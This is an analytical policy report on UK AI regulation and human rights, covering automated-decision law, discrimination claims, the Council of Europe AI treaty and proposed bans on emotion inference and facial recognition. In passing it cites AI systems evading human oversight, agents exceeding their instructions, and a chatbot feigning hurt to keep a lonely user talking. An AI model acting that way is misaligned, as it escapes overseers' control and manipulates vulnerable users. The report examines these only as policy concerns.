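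On 12 October Narayan said only that ministers were "considering" how the bill's rules could deal better with AI. His examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-related risk across organisations, and learning from incidents. The Cabinet Office added that these risks included loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight.

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that would help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry were to follow.

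Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes the amendment sound far more ambitious. In Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. A developer could be subject to these powers because of who its customers are. For example, if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service.

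Smith's article, an opinion piece by an opponent of the clause, describes the most that ministers could do with it, while Telecompaper describes the clause's purpose. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clause can give ministers wide powers and let them decide later how to use them. If so, ministers will make many of the important decisions, such as which incidents companies must report and when the government may inspect them, during the consultation and in secondary legislation.

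Human rights groups have reason to worry about this arrangement. Telecompaper mentions only industry as a party to the consultation. Narayan had said he would involve parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures, none of whom represent the people on whom organisations use AI. Parliament also had little time to examine the amendment. Smith expected its only real opportunity to be Monday 26 October, one week after the government tabled it.

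The amendment complicates the claim that ministers are not legislating on AI. If Smith is right about its scope, ministers have asked for some of the powers one would expect in an AI bill, such as inspection and sanctions, but only where an essential service is at risk from a cyber incident. The amendment would probably not affect an unreliable hiring program or a face recognition system that worked as the police intended.

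### A preference for narrow laws

The government has shown the same preference in its other measures, which usually address one harm, often by adding to an existing law or bill.

| Harm | What the government has done or proposed |
|---|---|
| Intimate images made with AI without consent | Banned the practice |
| AI models that can produce child sexual abuse material | Made specific provision for developers' criminal liability |
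| Harmful content from chatbots outside the Online Safety Act | Sought powers to bring them within it |
| Poor use of personal data in AI and automated decisions | Told the data protection regulator to write a code of practice |
| AI-related cyber incidents affecting essential services | Tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |

These laws have advantages. They are usually clear about whom they apply to and what they forbid, and Parliament can pass them without first agreeing on a definition of AI. Some also protect human rights, even if ministers don't describe them that way. For example, a ban on making sexualised deepfakes, which the committee used as one of its examples, protects women's privacy and dignity.

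Ministers have mostly not given human rights as their reason for acting. In the written statement of 12 October, Narayan wrote about fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but did not mention human rights, discrimination or the committee's report. He said in his speech that technological change should serve "human dignity", but the new measures that followed were about security.

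The reason for legislating affects what the law covers. Ministers who legislate to stop cyberattacks will regulate systems that attackers could exploit, but will have no particular reason to ask whether an accurate and secure system is unfair to the people it assesses. The committee would ask about discrimination, privacy and redress whenever an AI system could significantly affect someone. That would cover many more systems, and many more organisations would have to pay for compliance, which is the cost ministers want to avoid.

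One exception is the code of practice in the table, which will explain how data protection law applies to AI and automated decisions. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) summarises a letter of 21 April about the code. Data protection is one of the committee's three main concerns, and the code could help with it in any sector. But the guidance will not be binding, and the regulator may largely decide what goes into it.

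The other exception is the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme in which companies could test AI products under lighter regulation. Narayan told the committee in February that human rights were among the first limits he thought of on what the scheme could relax. This is modest evidence of his priorities, because a human rights committee had just asked him about it. The government had also not finished designing the scheme.

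### Disagreements inside the government

Breese said the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The public evidence for this is mainly statements by different ministers and officials.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the clearest statement against a law in a BBC interview on 6 December. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026), he rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, partly because Britain might then lose access to the newest models. He also said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

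Reynolds had also been business secretary in July 2024, when the government promised to seek legislation on these same models. An interview is not a formal change of policy, but after this one the government seems unlikely to keep that promise. Narayan had said in September that the full range of interventions was under consideration, but by December a more senior colleague had publicly ruled out one of the most important.

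His remarks are also difficult to reconcile with the October amendment, at least as Smith describes it. The government was apparently asking for the power to make some developers test their models, even though it thinks compulsory testing would be counterproductive. The two positions are compatible if ministers want a power for particular cases involving essential services but no general rule for every new model. Neither Reynolds nor Narayan seems to have explained the difference publicly.

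Others in the British state want more testing. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of the intelligence agency MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm in a speech shortly before the interview. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reported that in October the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, also called for more testing of models. The split is easy to exaggerate, because something can be normal practice without being a legal duty, and the Bank is independent of ministers. Metreweli and Reynolds could both be content if every developer handed over its models voluntarily, and would differ only if one refused.

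Some of the disagreement probably comes from how Burnham divided responsibility for AI. The business department will be the first to notice if an American company holds back a product, and the Cabinet Office will be the first to know if a model is dangerous. Narayan works across both, which may explain why he has promised to legislate wherever necessary but insists he does not want a bill for its own sake. The two statements are compatible, but they leave open what he would consider necessary.

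Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials are wary of a new regulator because the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models. People who take the dangers of AI seriously might therefore still oppose a law, because they could lose their best way of finding out what the models can do.

None of these arguments is mainly about the committee's proposals for everyday uses of AI. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Reynolds defended the sector-based approach as a whole, but his main objection was about access to advanced American systems. That objection has little force against a rule requiring employers to tell staff when software has assessed them, or councils to be able to explain a decision. Ministers could reject a law on frontier models and still accept much of what the committee asked for, but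 they have hardly discussed that option in public.

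## Whether existing law already protects people

Ministers' main answer to the committee is that existing law already covers everyday uses of AI. Narayan's former department told the inquiry in writing that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". When Baroness Chakrabarti put that sentence to Narayan in February, he confirmed that it applied to government departments too. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave people harmed by AI unable to get redress. The two positions overlap, since much of what the committee complains about is already unlawful. The dispute is largely about whether the people affected could find out that it had happened and prove it.

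### The laws that apply now

No UK statute regulates AI in general. Someone harmed by an AI system has to rely on laws Parliament wrote for other purposes.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Human Rights Act 1998** | Public authorities, and private bodies when they carry out public functions | A court claim for breach of rights such as privacy |
| **Equality Act 2010** | Employers, landlords, schools, businesses that serve the public, and public bodies | A claim for discrimination over race, sex, disability, age or another protected characteristic |
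| **UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018** | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Access to the data, safeguards for some automated decisions, a complaint to the regulator, compensation in court |
| **Employment law** | Employers | A claim for unfair dismissal, for employees who qualify |
| **Contract and negligence** | Anyone who broke a contract or a duty of care | Compensation for the loss |

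In the exchange published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan at first listed the Human Rights Act among the laws that AI developers must obey. Chakrabarti pointed out that the Act applies only to public authorities, which leaves a possible gap where private companies use AI. Narayan replied that companies, and employers in particular, must comply with equality law, and Chakrabarti accepted this for employment. Narayan could have made a broader claim, because the Equality Act also covers shops, banks and landlords.

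However, equality law deals only with unequal treatment. An employer that monitors all its staff's keystrokes may be treating them all the same. A council worker could argue that this breached her right to privacy under the Human Rights Act, but a supermarket worker could not bring that claim against her employer. Ravi Naik, a data protection solicitor, raised this problem at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' first hearing on AI in July 2025. He said that private companies build and use most AI, and asked what we mean by human rights against private actors.

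Data protection law fills part of this gap because it binds both companies and public bodies. It is also the only law in the table with specific rules on automated decisions, and Parliament had just loosened those rules.

### What the 2025 Act changed

Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally barred organisations from making important decisions about people by automated means alone. It allowed such decisions if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary, or another law authorised them.

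The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with four new articles. An organisation may now make most such decisions automatically, as long as it gives the person four safeguards:

- information about the decision;
- a chance to make representations about it;
- human intervention by the organisation;
- a way to contest the decision.

These safeguards apply only when a "significant" decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect, is taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from data about them.

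A version of the old restriction survives for especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or trade union membership. If a decision rests even partly on such data, an organisation generally needs explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest, before it leaves the decision to software. A worker therefore has more protection if software marks them down partly for sick leave than if it marks them down for slow typing.

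Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the regulator describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs examining the bill that, except where sensitive data was used, it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. Louise Hooper, a human rights barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 17 December 2025 that campaign groups would say the Act had "watered down" the existing protections.

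Narayan disagreed when Chakrabarti asked him about it. He argued that the Act had not removed any rights, because people could still learn about an automated decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. He said ministers had not wanted to prescribe in legislation where organisations should use such a new technology.

The critics are right about the law, though the practical loss is smaller than they suggest. A person used to have a right not to face most such decisions, and now has a right to object after one has been made. But the old exceptions were fairly wide, and organisations that used them already had to offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The people who lost most are those whom organisations could not lawfully have made automated decisions about before. Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Law Society, told the committee that organisations no longer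 need a person's consent and can rely on their own legitimate interests instead.

### A claim under current law

A private company that runs a call centre might buy software that scores staff on their calls, log-in times and breaks. If the software flags a worker as a problem, a manager might give her a formal warning without her knowing that the software exists.

Her first difficulty is finding out. What the company must tell her about the decision depends on what the manager did:

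- If the software issued the warning by itself, the four safeguards probably apply, and the company must give her information about the decision.
- If the manager signed whatever the software produced, the safeguards should still apply, because a signature alone is not meaningful involvement. The company may well believe otherwise.
- If the manager listened to her calls and considered her explanation, the safeguards do not apply, even if the manager would never have looked at her without the flag.

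Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the legal charity JUSTICE, identified the third case as a serious gap. She told the committee that people have a right to information about a fully automated decision, but no equivalent right when a person is also involved in the process. The company must still publish a privacy notice explaining broadly how it uses personal data. The worker can also make a subject access request, which obliges the company to give her a copy of the data it holds about her, normally within a month. The copy should include her scores, but few people make such a request about software they have never heard of.

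The evidence on the second case comes from recruitment, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports that many of them were probably making fully automated decisions without all the safeguards that the law requires. *Recruitment Rewired*, a law firm's article on the findings (Carter, 2026), explains that many of these employers thought they were using automated tools only to support human decisions. Some gave candidates only general information about the tools or referred them to another company's privacy policy. The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO was not auditing them, so the findings do not show how common the problem is nationally. The problem may be worse than the findings suggest, because employers with something to hide are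 unlikely to have volunteered.

If a colleague tells her about the software, the obvious choice is to sue her employer, which made the decision and is responsible under both equality law and data protection law. She has no contract with the software company. To sue it for negligence, she would have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss, which would be difficult and expensive. She cannot use the Human Rights Act against either company.

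Next she has to prove that the employer acted unlawfully, which depends heavily on why the software flagged her. If it marks down people with her accent, she may have a claim for indirect race discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice applied to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. She would need some evidence that the software flags people of her ethnic group more often than others, but she has only her own scores. The employer may never have compared the groups. Carter reports that many employers in the ICO's study had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair.

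The Equality Act already gives claimants some help in proving discrimination. Once a claimant has proved facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place, the employer must prove that it did not. But in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled against a postman whom Royal Mail had repeatedly turned down for other jobs, because he had not proved enough facts to shift the burden of proof. Proving those facts is harder when software makes the decision, because the claimant cannot point to a remark or to a manager's past behaviour.

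If the software makes the same mistakes whatever a worker's ethnicity, such as confusing a slow computer with a slow worker, she has no discrimination claim. She can complain that the company holds inaccurate data about her or has used her data unfairly, and she can seek compensation in court if this caused her damage or distress. She may have a better claim if the company dismisses her. An employment tribunal would ask whether her employer had reasonable grounds and had investigated reasonably, and an employer that relied on an unexplained score would probably struggle to show either. That claim can succeed without anyone working out how the software reached its result.

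A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position than an employee. She can claim discrimination in the same way, but she cannot claim unfair dismissal because she was never employed, and employers are generally free to turn people down for poor reasons. She will also usually know less about what happened, because she has no colleagues inside the company to tell her. Her main advantage is that a rejection is likely to count as a significant decision, whereas an employer could argue that flagging an existing member of staff only started an inquiry.

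Even a strong claim may therefore fail in practice because the person never learns of it or learns too late. Discrimination claims must be brought within a few months of the act complained of. Tribunals can extend this limit when they think it is fair, but the person would have to ask.

### When a public body makes the decision

Someone affected by a council, a government department or the police has more legal protection. She can rely on the Human Rights Act, and public bodies have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality. She may also be able to ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

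Lefley told the committee that theoretical access to judicial review was not enough. She said public authorities and police forces had used AI and automated decisions a great deal, but there had been only one case about police use of face recognition, because most people lack the time or money to bring one. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that the systems are lawful.

Lefley gave an example of what a claimant would need to know. The Home Office had recently released evidence about the software that police use to search for faces in stored images. According to Lefley, the software was 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women, and police had been using it for more than a year. The police had no obligation to tell an arrested person whether the software had contributed to the case, so that person had no way of knowing. Someone who knew could at least have asked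 a lawyer to challenge the match.

The 2025 Act gives the police extra room to withhold information. They can set aside the four safeguards for reasons such as avoiding harm to an investigation, provided a person then meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as "entirely automated" only if a human being has no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer could have intervened but never did. There are good reasons for secrecy in both fields, but it gives the people affected less chance of discovering a mistake.

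Central government publishes records of some of the algorithms it uses under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Hooper said that many algorithms were missing, although departments had been told to use the standard, and she recommended making it a legal requirement. The records would show that a department uses a benefits algorithm, for instance, but a claimant would still have to find out whether the department had used it on her.

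### The same claim under the committee's proposals

The committee wants organisations to say when they are using AI that significantly affects people, and to provide "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (quoted by Rijo). It also wants stronger rules on automated decisions. The table shows what this would change for the call-centre worker.

| Stage of the claim | Current law | The committee's proposals |
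|---|---|---|
| Learning about the software | A general privacy notice, plus specific information if nobody was meaningfully involved | A clear statement that the company uses the software, and what for |
| Getting a person to review the decision | A right if the software effectively decided alone | Stronger rules, with a properly informed and independent reviewer |
| Complaining | Different bodies for data protection and discrimination | One AI regulator as the central point of contact |
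| Proving discrimination | She must first produce facts that suggest it | The same, although the regulator could look for a pattern |
| Getting compensation | A tribunal or court | "Avenues of redress", in a form not yet specified |

The biggest improvement is in the first row. The company would have to tell her about the software even if the manager had made the final decision carefully, which would close the gap that Lefley described. She would know about the software before the warning arrived, so she could ask for her scores while she still had time to bring a claim.

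However, employers already have to explain how they use personal data, and the ICO found that many do so vaguely. A new duty could produce further vague notices. An explanation would be useful to this worker only if it covered her own case as well as the system's general purpose. Crick (2026) similarly argues in *Human rights in the loop* that people may learn little about what happened to them from a general account of how a system works. Crick is the chief scientific adviser at the culture and digital department, but was writing in a personal capacity.

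Companies may object that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets, but Hooper asked the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this. She said the public needed to know that a company was using AI, what data went in, what the company did with the system, and whether it had properly tested the results for breaches of human rights, but did not need its commercial secrets. Courts already deal with confidential material in separate hearings, so secrecy can justify controlling who sees certain information but not withholding all of it.

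The committee is asking for less new law on human review than it may appear. The ICO already considers that a token reviewer does not count under the current rules. A clearer statute would still help, because so many employers in the ICO's study seem to have misunderstood their position. According to Crick, the committee says a reviewer should have enough knowledge and independence to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have the authority and time to act on that view.

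Better review may not do everything the committee hopes. Crick cites a 2022 study by Green of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably, which can make a flawed system look safer than it is. Even an independent manager who reviews 200 flags a week will probably agree with most of them. This is a reason to test the software before anyone uses it, which the committee also wants, but it does not count against giving this worker a second opinion.

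### Who should have to prove discrimination

None of these changes would give the worker the group figures she needs. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, which the University of Hertfordshire lists among its research, proposed a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination and compulsory bias assessments of high-risk systems.

The Equality Act already shifts the burden of proof partway through a case, so the proposal matters only if the shift would come earlier. A strong version might require the worker to show only that the employer used AI on her and that she suffered as a result. The employer would then have to prove that the system had not discriminated. This would put the burden on the party that can get the evidence, since the employer can compare results across its workforce and ask its supplier for test data. It would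 also give employers a reason to demand that data before they buy a system.

The drawback is that some employers would lose cases in which they had done nothing wrong. A small business may have flagged six people in a year, which is too few to prove anything about fairness. If its supplier refused to help, the business could not defend itself. Employers might settle weak claims or go back to unrecorded human judgement, which can discriminate too and is harder to check.

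One compromise would shift the burden of proof early only if the employer had failed to disclose the software or to assess it for bias. The two halves of the Hertfordshire submission would then support each other, and small employers could protect themselves by buying software that had already been tested. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice does not mention the burden of proof, even though this is where a worker's claim is most likely to fail.

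### The case for keeping or mending existing law

The best argument for existing law is that it sometimes works. In 2024 Uber Eats reached a financial settlement with Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who had lost access to its app after face recognition checks failed to recognise him. He had brought his claim under ordinary equality law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped to fund it. Unlike the call-centre worker, he knew about the software from the start, because the app had asked him to photograph himself.

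Data protection law has also produced results. A witness from Privacy International told the inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that its case against Clearview AI had led to an order to delete data. Clearview had collected people's photographs from social media and sold face recognition services to police forces. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO had ordered some employers to fix their practices and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations. The ICO did not need an AI Bill to do this, and because it looked at employers' systems directly, no rejected applicant had to sue.

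Automated decisions can also benefit the people they affect. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) points out that software can process many applications quickly and consistently. Participants in the regulator's research accepted that it could reduce bias but worried that it could also introduce new kinds. A law that banned employers from using such tools would not necessarily make hiring fairer.

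Enforcement should also get somewhat easier. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that the 2025 Act expanded the ICO's powers and, from 19 June 2026, introduced a statutory system for data protection complaints. Organisations must now give people a way to complain to them directly. The ICO is also revising its guidance on automated decisions, separately from the code of practice that ministers have told it to write. Guidance can explain what counts as meaningful human involvement, and employers who had only misunderstood the rules would have little reason to ignore it.

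Ministers could go further without a new Act. The 2025 Act lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could say, for example, that a manager who sees only a score has not been meaningfully involved. They could also add to the four safeguards, perhaps by requiring reasons for each individual decision. But a future minister could use the same power to weaken protection by declaring that very light review is enough, and no minister could use it to extend the safeguards to decisions in which a person was meaningfully involved.

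That last change would need a short amendment to the Act. While the bill was going through Parliament, Open Rights Group's *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025) recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. This would help the call-centre worker almost as much as the committee's disclosure duty would. It would also help people dealing with landlords, lenders and councils, because data protection law applies to all three.

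Another possibility is a law for one field, such as employment. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), drafted for the TUC, the UK's federation of trade unions, deals with discrimination in high-risk decisions about workers and jobseekers, and would let people complain to an employment tribunal. Ministers who prefer narrow laws could adopt something like it without changing their general approach.

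This is a serious problem for the committee's argument. The worker's case shows that Parliament should change the law, but most of what she needs would fit into a few clauses on data protection and employment. Narayan made little use of this advantage in February. He told the committee that people had several routes to redress, through the courts, the ICO and employment law. But when Lord Murray of Blidworth asked how anyone monitored the four safeguards in practice, he said the question was outside his area and offered to reply in writing. The government was relying on these safeguards to justify the 2025 Act, so its minister for AI could have been expected to know the answer.

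Small amendments would also leave some harms untouched. Wong told the committee that automated decisions might each look broadly free from bias but together form a discriminatory pattern that nobody spots. Individual complaints are a poor way to find such patterns, however good each person's rights are. Hooper noted that the strictest data protection rules depend on the type of data a system uses, even though other data can stand in for it. A program that has no data on people's ethnicity may use their postcodes and produce much the same result.

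Lefley thought preventing harm was much better than relying on complaints. If she is right, the case for a general AI Bill depends mainly on whether developers and deployers should have to look for these patterns in advance, rather than on the failings of claims like this worker's.

### What the Framework Convention would add

The committee wants the AI Bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention, which would affect the same questions of disclosure and redress. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The UK signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius.

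*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an academic article, lists the treaty's broad principles as human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection, reliability and risk management. The treaty's rules on remedies are more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions the system made or "substantially informed". They must also give people an effective way to complain to the authorities.

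The treaty's phrase "substantially informed" would cover a decision that a manager made about the call-centre worker after seeing the software's flag. The four safeguards in UK law do not cover such a decision. On this point, the treaty is closer to the committee's position than to the government's.

Ratifying the treaty would not by itself give her a claim. To ratify a treaty, ministers normally put it before Parliament for 21 sitting days and, if neither House objects, formally tell the other countries that the UK accepts it. The UK is then bound in international law, but British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has put its contents into domestic law. She also could not take a complaint under this treaty to an international court. These limits are the strongest reason for asking for both ratification and a Bill.

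The treaty also lets governments choose whether to comply through legislative, administrative or other measures, according to a European Commission proposal published by EU Monitor. Ministers could therefore ratify it and say that the Equality Act and data protection law already do what it requires. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty does not claim to be an authoritative interpretation, so it would not settle an argument about whether UK law was good enough. The committee is trying to stop ministers from ratifying the treaty without changing anything by asking for a Bill that gives it "full effect".

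Each country must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply the same obligations or deal with the risks in another suitable way. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the treaty but was disappointed that it would not bind companies as fully as public authorities. Under the looser option, ratification might not help the call-centre worker, although it would help a council worker in the same position.

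At the December hearing, Alex Sobel asked Hooper whether existing law could make private companies respect human rights in their use of AI. He thought the law was "wholly insufficient", and she was inclined to agree. She said the government could write human rights requirements into its contracts with suppliers, but that contracts between businesses were left to the businesses themselves, and that legislation probably needed some changes. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European civil liberties organisation ECNL urged the government to speed up ratification.

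Ministers say they support the treaty. In February, Sir Desmond Swayne asked Narayan what was preventing ratification, and acknowledged that no other signatory had ratified it. Narayan said he saw "no significant obstacles", because the treaty was largely about countries applying their existing human rights rules to AI, but he said the work was extensive. Swayne then asked how the government would extend the obligations to the whole private sector. Narayan said officials were still working out how to fit the treaty into UK law and the sector-led approach, and that whether its scope would expand that way was "still an open question".

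His two answers are hard to reconcile. Ratifying the treaty should not take years of work if it mostly restates existing law. If it instead requires new duties for private companies, that would help explain the work, but it would also help explain why the committee asked for a Bill.

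## Which uses of AI should be banned

Rights to information and redress help people only after an organisation has used AI on them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to ban outright the use of AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or ...", as quoted by Rijo. It would also prohibit anyone from developing or supplying very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control.

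The exact list would follow a public consultation, so ministers could agree to consult without agreeing to ban anything. A consultation would also take time. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which opened on 4 December, the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. It published the response nearly 38 weeks after the consultation closed, and Parliament has yet to pass the proposed law.

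The committee has better evidence for some of these bans than for others. The examples of harm in its summary include profiling and face recognition, but not subliminal techniques or emotional inference.

### Subliminal techniques

A subliminal technique is meant to influence people through something they do not consciously notice, such as an image shown on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. Psychologists have generally found the effects to be small and short-lived. AI might strengthen them by trying thousands of versions and learning which ones change each person's behaviour.

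The committee notes that UK law has no equivalent to its proposed bans. This is true of AI-specific rules, but the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set standards that stop television and radio broadcasters from influencing people's minds without their knowledge, such as through subliminal messages. No such rule covers apps, games and websites in general, although consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers or put undue pressure on them.

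The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The committee's phrase has no harm threshold and does not mention open manipulation. The omission of open manipulation matters more. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking by pretending to be hurt when she leaves is not using a subliminal technique, because she can read every word. According to the committee's transcript, when Lord Alton raised the danger of chatbots at the February hearing, he was talking about people who had asked AI how to kill themselves, and a ban on subliminal techniques would not have protected them.

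Ministers do not seem to have commented publicly on this ban. They could accept it with little difficulty, since few honest businesses depend on messages their customers cannot see.

### Emotional inference

Some software estimates how people feel from their faces, voices, posture or writing. Developers usually train it on recordings that people have labelled "angry", "happy" and so on, and it looks for the same patterns in new ones.

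The labels describe how someone looks or sounds, which is a poor guide to what they feel. A 2019 review of the evidence on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when concentrating. An employer that scored call-centre staff on the warmth of their voices might mark a worker down for her accent or a cold.

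More accurate software would solve that problem but create another, because her employer would then know when she was miserable. This is the best argument for a ban over a duty to test, since testing can't settle whether an employer should have software that works.

UK law does not specifically restrict emotional inference. Data protection law gives biometric data (measurements of someone's body or behaviour) extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify a person, and software can infer someone's mood without identifying them. The general rules on fairness still apply to any personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office said in 2022 that it had yet to see emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements, but did not ban it.

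The EU's AI Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The TUC's draft bill would stop employers from using emotion recognition to the detriment of workers or jobseekers. The committee's phrase is not limited to any setting, so, read literally, it would cover much more.

| Use | EU AI Act | TUC's draft bill | Committee's phrase, read literally |
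|---|---|---|---|
| An employer disciplines a worker because software thought she sounded angry | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| An employer records the same scores but does nothing with them | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned |
| A school uses cameras to judge whether pupils are happy | Banned | Not covered | Banned |
| A call centre measures how angry its customers are | Allowed, with a duty to tell them | Not covered | Banned |
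| An app helps an autistic person to read other people's expressions | Allowed in most settings | Not covered | Banned |

The last row shows why a complete ban would need exceptions. The EU's version is the best starting point of the three, because workers and pupils cannot easily refuse or leave, but it does not cover software that judges staff moods from their emails. A weakness of the TUC's version, as with most employment claims, is that a worker must first find out about the software.

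Ministers have not answered this proposal either, but the Home Office may be moving towards regulating police use rather than banning it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*, the department's consultation proposed a statutory framework for police use of biometric technologies and "inferential" ones, which draw conclusions about what people are doing or feeling. A framework could still forbid some inferential technologies, but frameworks usually set conditions for use.

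### Profiling

Lenders, insurers and tax inspectors all profile people, so a ban on all profiling would be unworkable. The committee would ban only "inappropriate" profiling, but it leaves the difficult question of which profiling is inappropriate to the consultation.

The harm from profiling is better documented, both in the prisoner profiling the committee heard about and in the welfare department's fraud algorithm. Equality law already forbids organisations from discriminating through profiling, but it does not ban any type of profiling in advance.

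The EU's Act gives three examples of how Parliament could make "inappropriate" more precise. It bans:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of their lives;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- using biometric data to work out someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

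Copying this list would change less in Britain than one might expect. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces used predictive policing, but most of their tools predicted where crime would happen, and the EU's ban applies to predictions about individuals. The committee's example, assessing prisoners' risk of violence, might also remain legal, because a prison can usually point to a prisoner's record as well as a profile. A duty to test these systems for bias would probably help prisoners more than a ban.

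Ministers have not said whether they would ban any form of profiling. They hold that existing law already makes organisations answerable for discriminatory results, which suggests they see no need for a ban.

### Facial recognition

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone the software matches. Retrospective facial recognition searches police photographs for a face from a stored image, such as CCTV footage of a burglary.

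No Act of Parliament specifically governs either. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complained that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies anyway. Police rely on their general powers and must follow human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The court did not ban the technology, and police forces kept using it under revised policies.

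On 4 November 2026, ten days before the reply to the committee was due, ministers said they would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the plan:

- Police could use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and based on intelligence, meaning that officers believed wanted people could be in the area.
- Independent testers would check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
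- A new watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Police would have to follow a new legal code of practice, and shops and other businesses would have a separate one.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers said the planned law would also apply to public bodies other than the police. They would include it in a Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner supported the plan but wanted Parliament to define the safeguards.

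This would improve on the present law, and it answers part of the committee's complaint. But it would regulate rather than ban a practice that ministers want to expand. They had already put £11 million towards tripling the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported that immigration officers had also received their own rules for the technology three weeks earlier, covering watchlists and accuracy.

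The Home Office justified the expansion with results from Croydon in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one a day. The suspects included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office gave no figures for similar areas without cameras. It also did not say how many faces the cameras had scanned or how often officers had stopped the wrong person.

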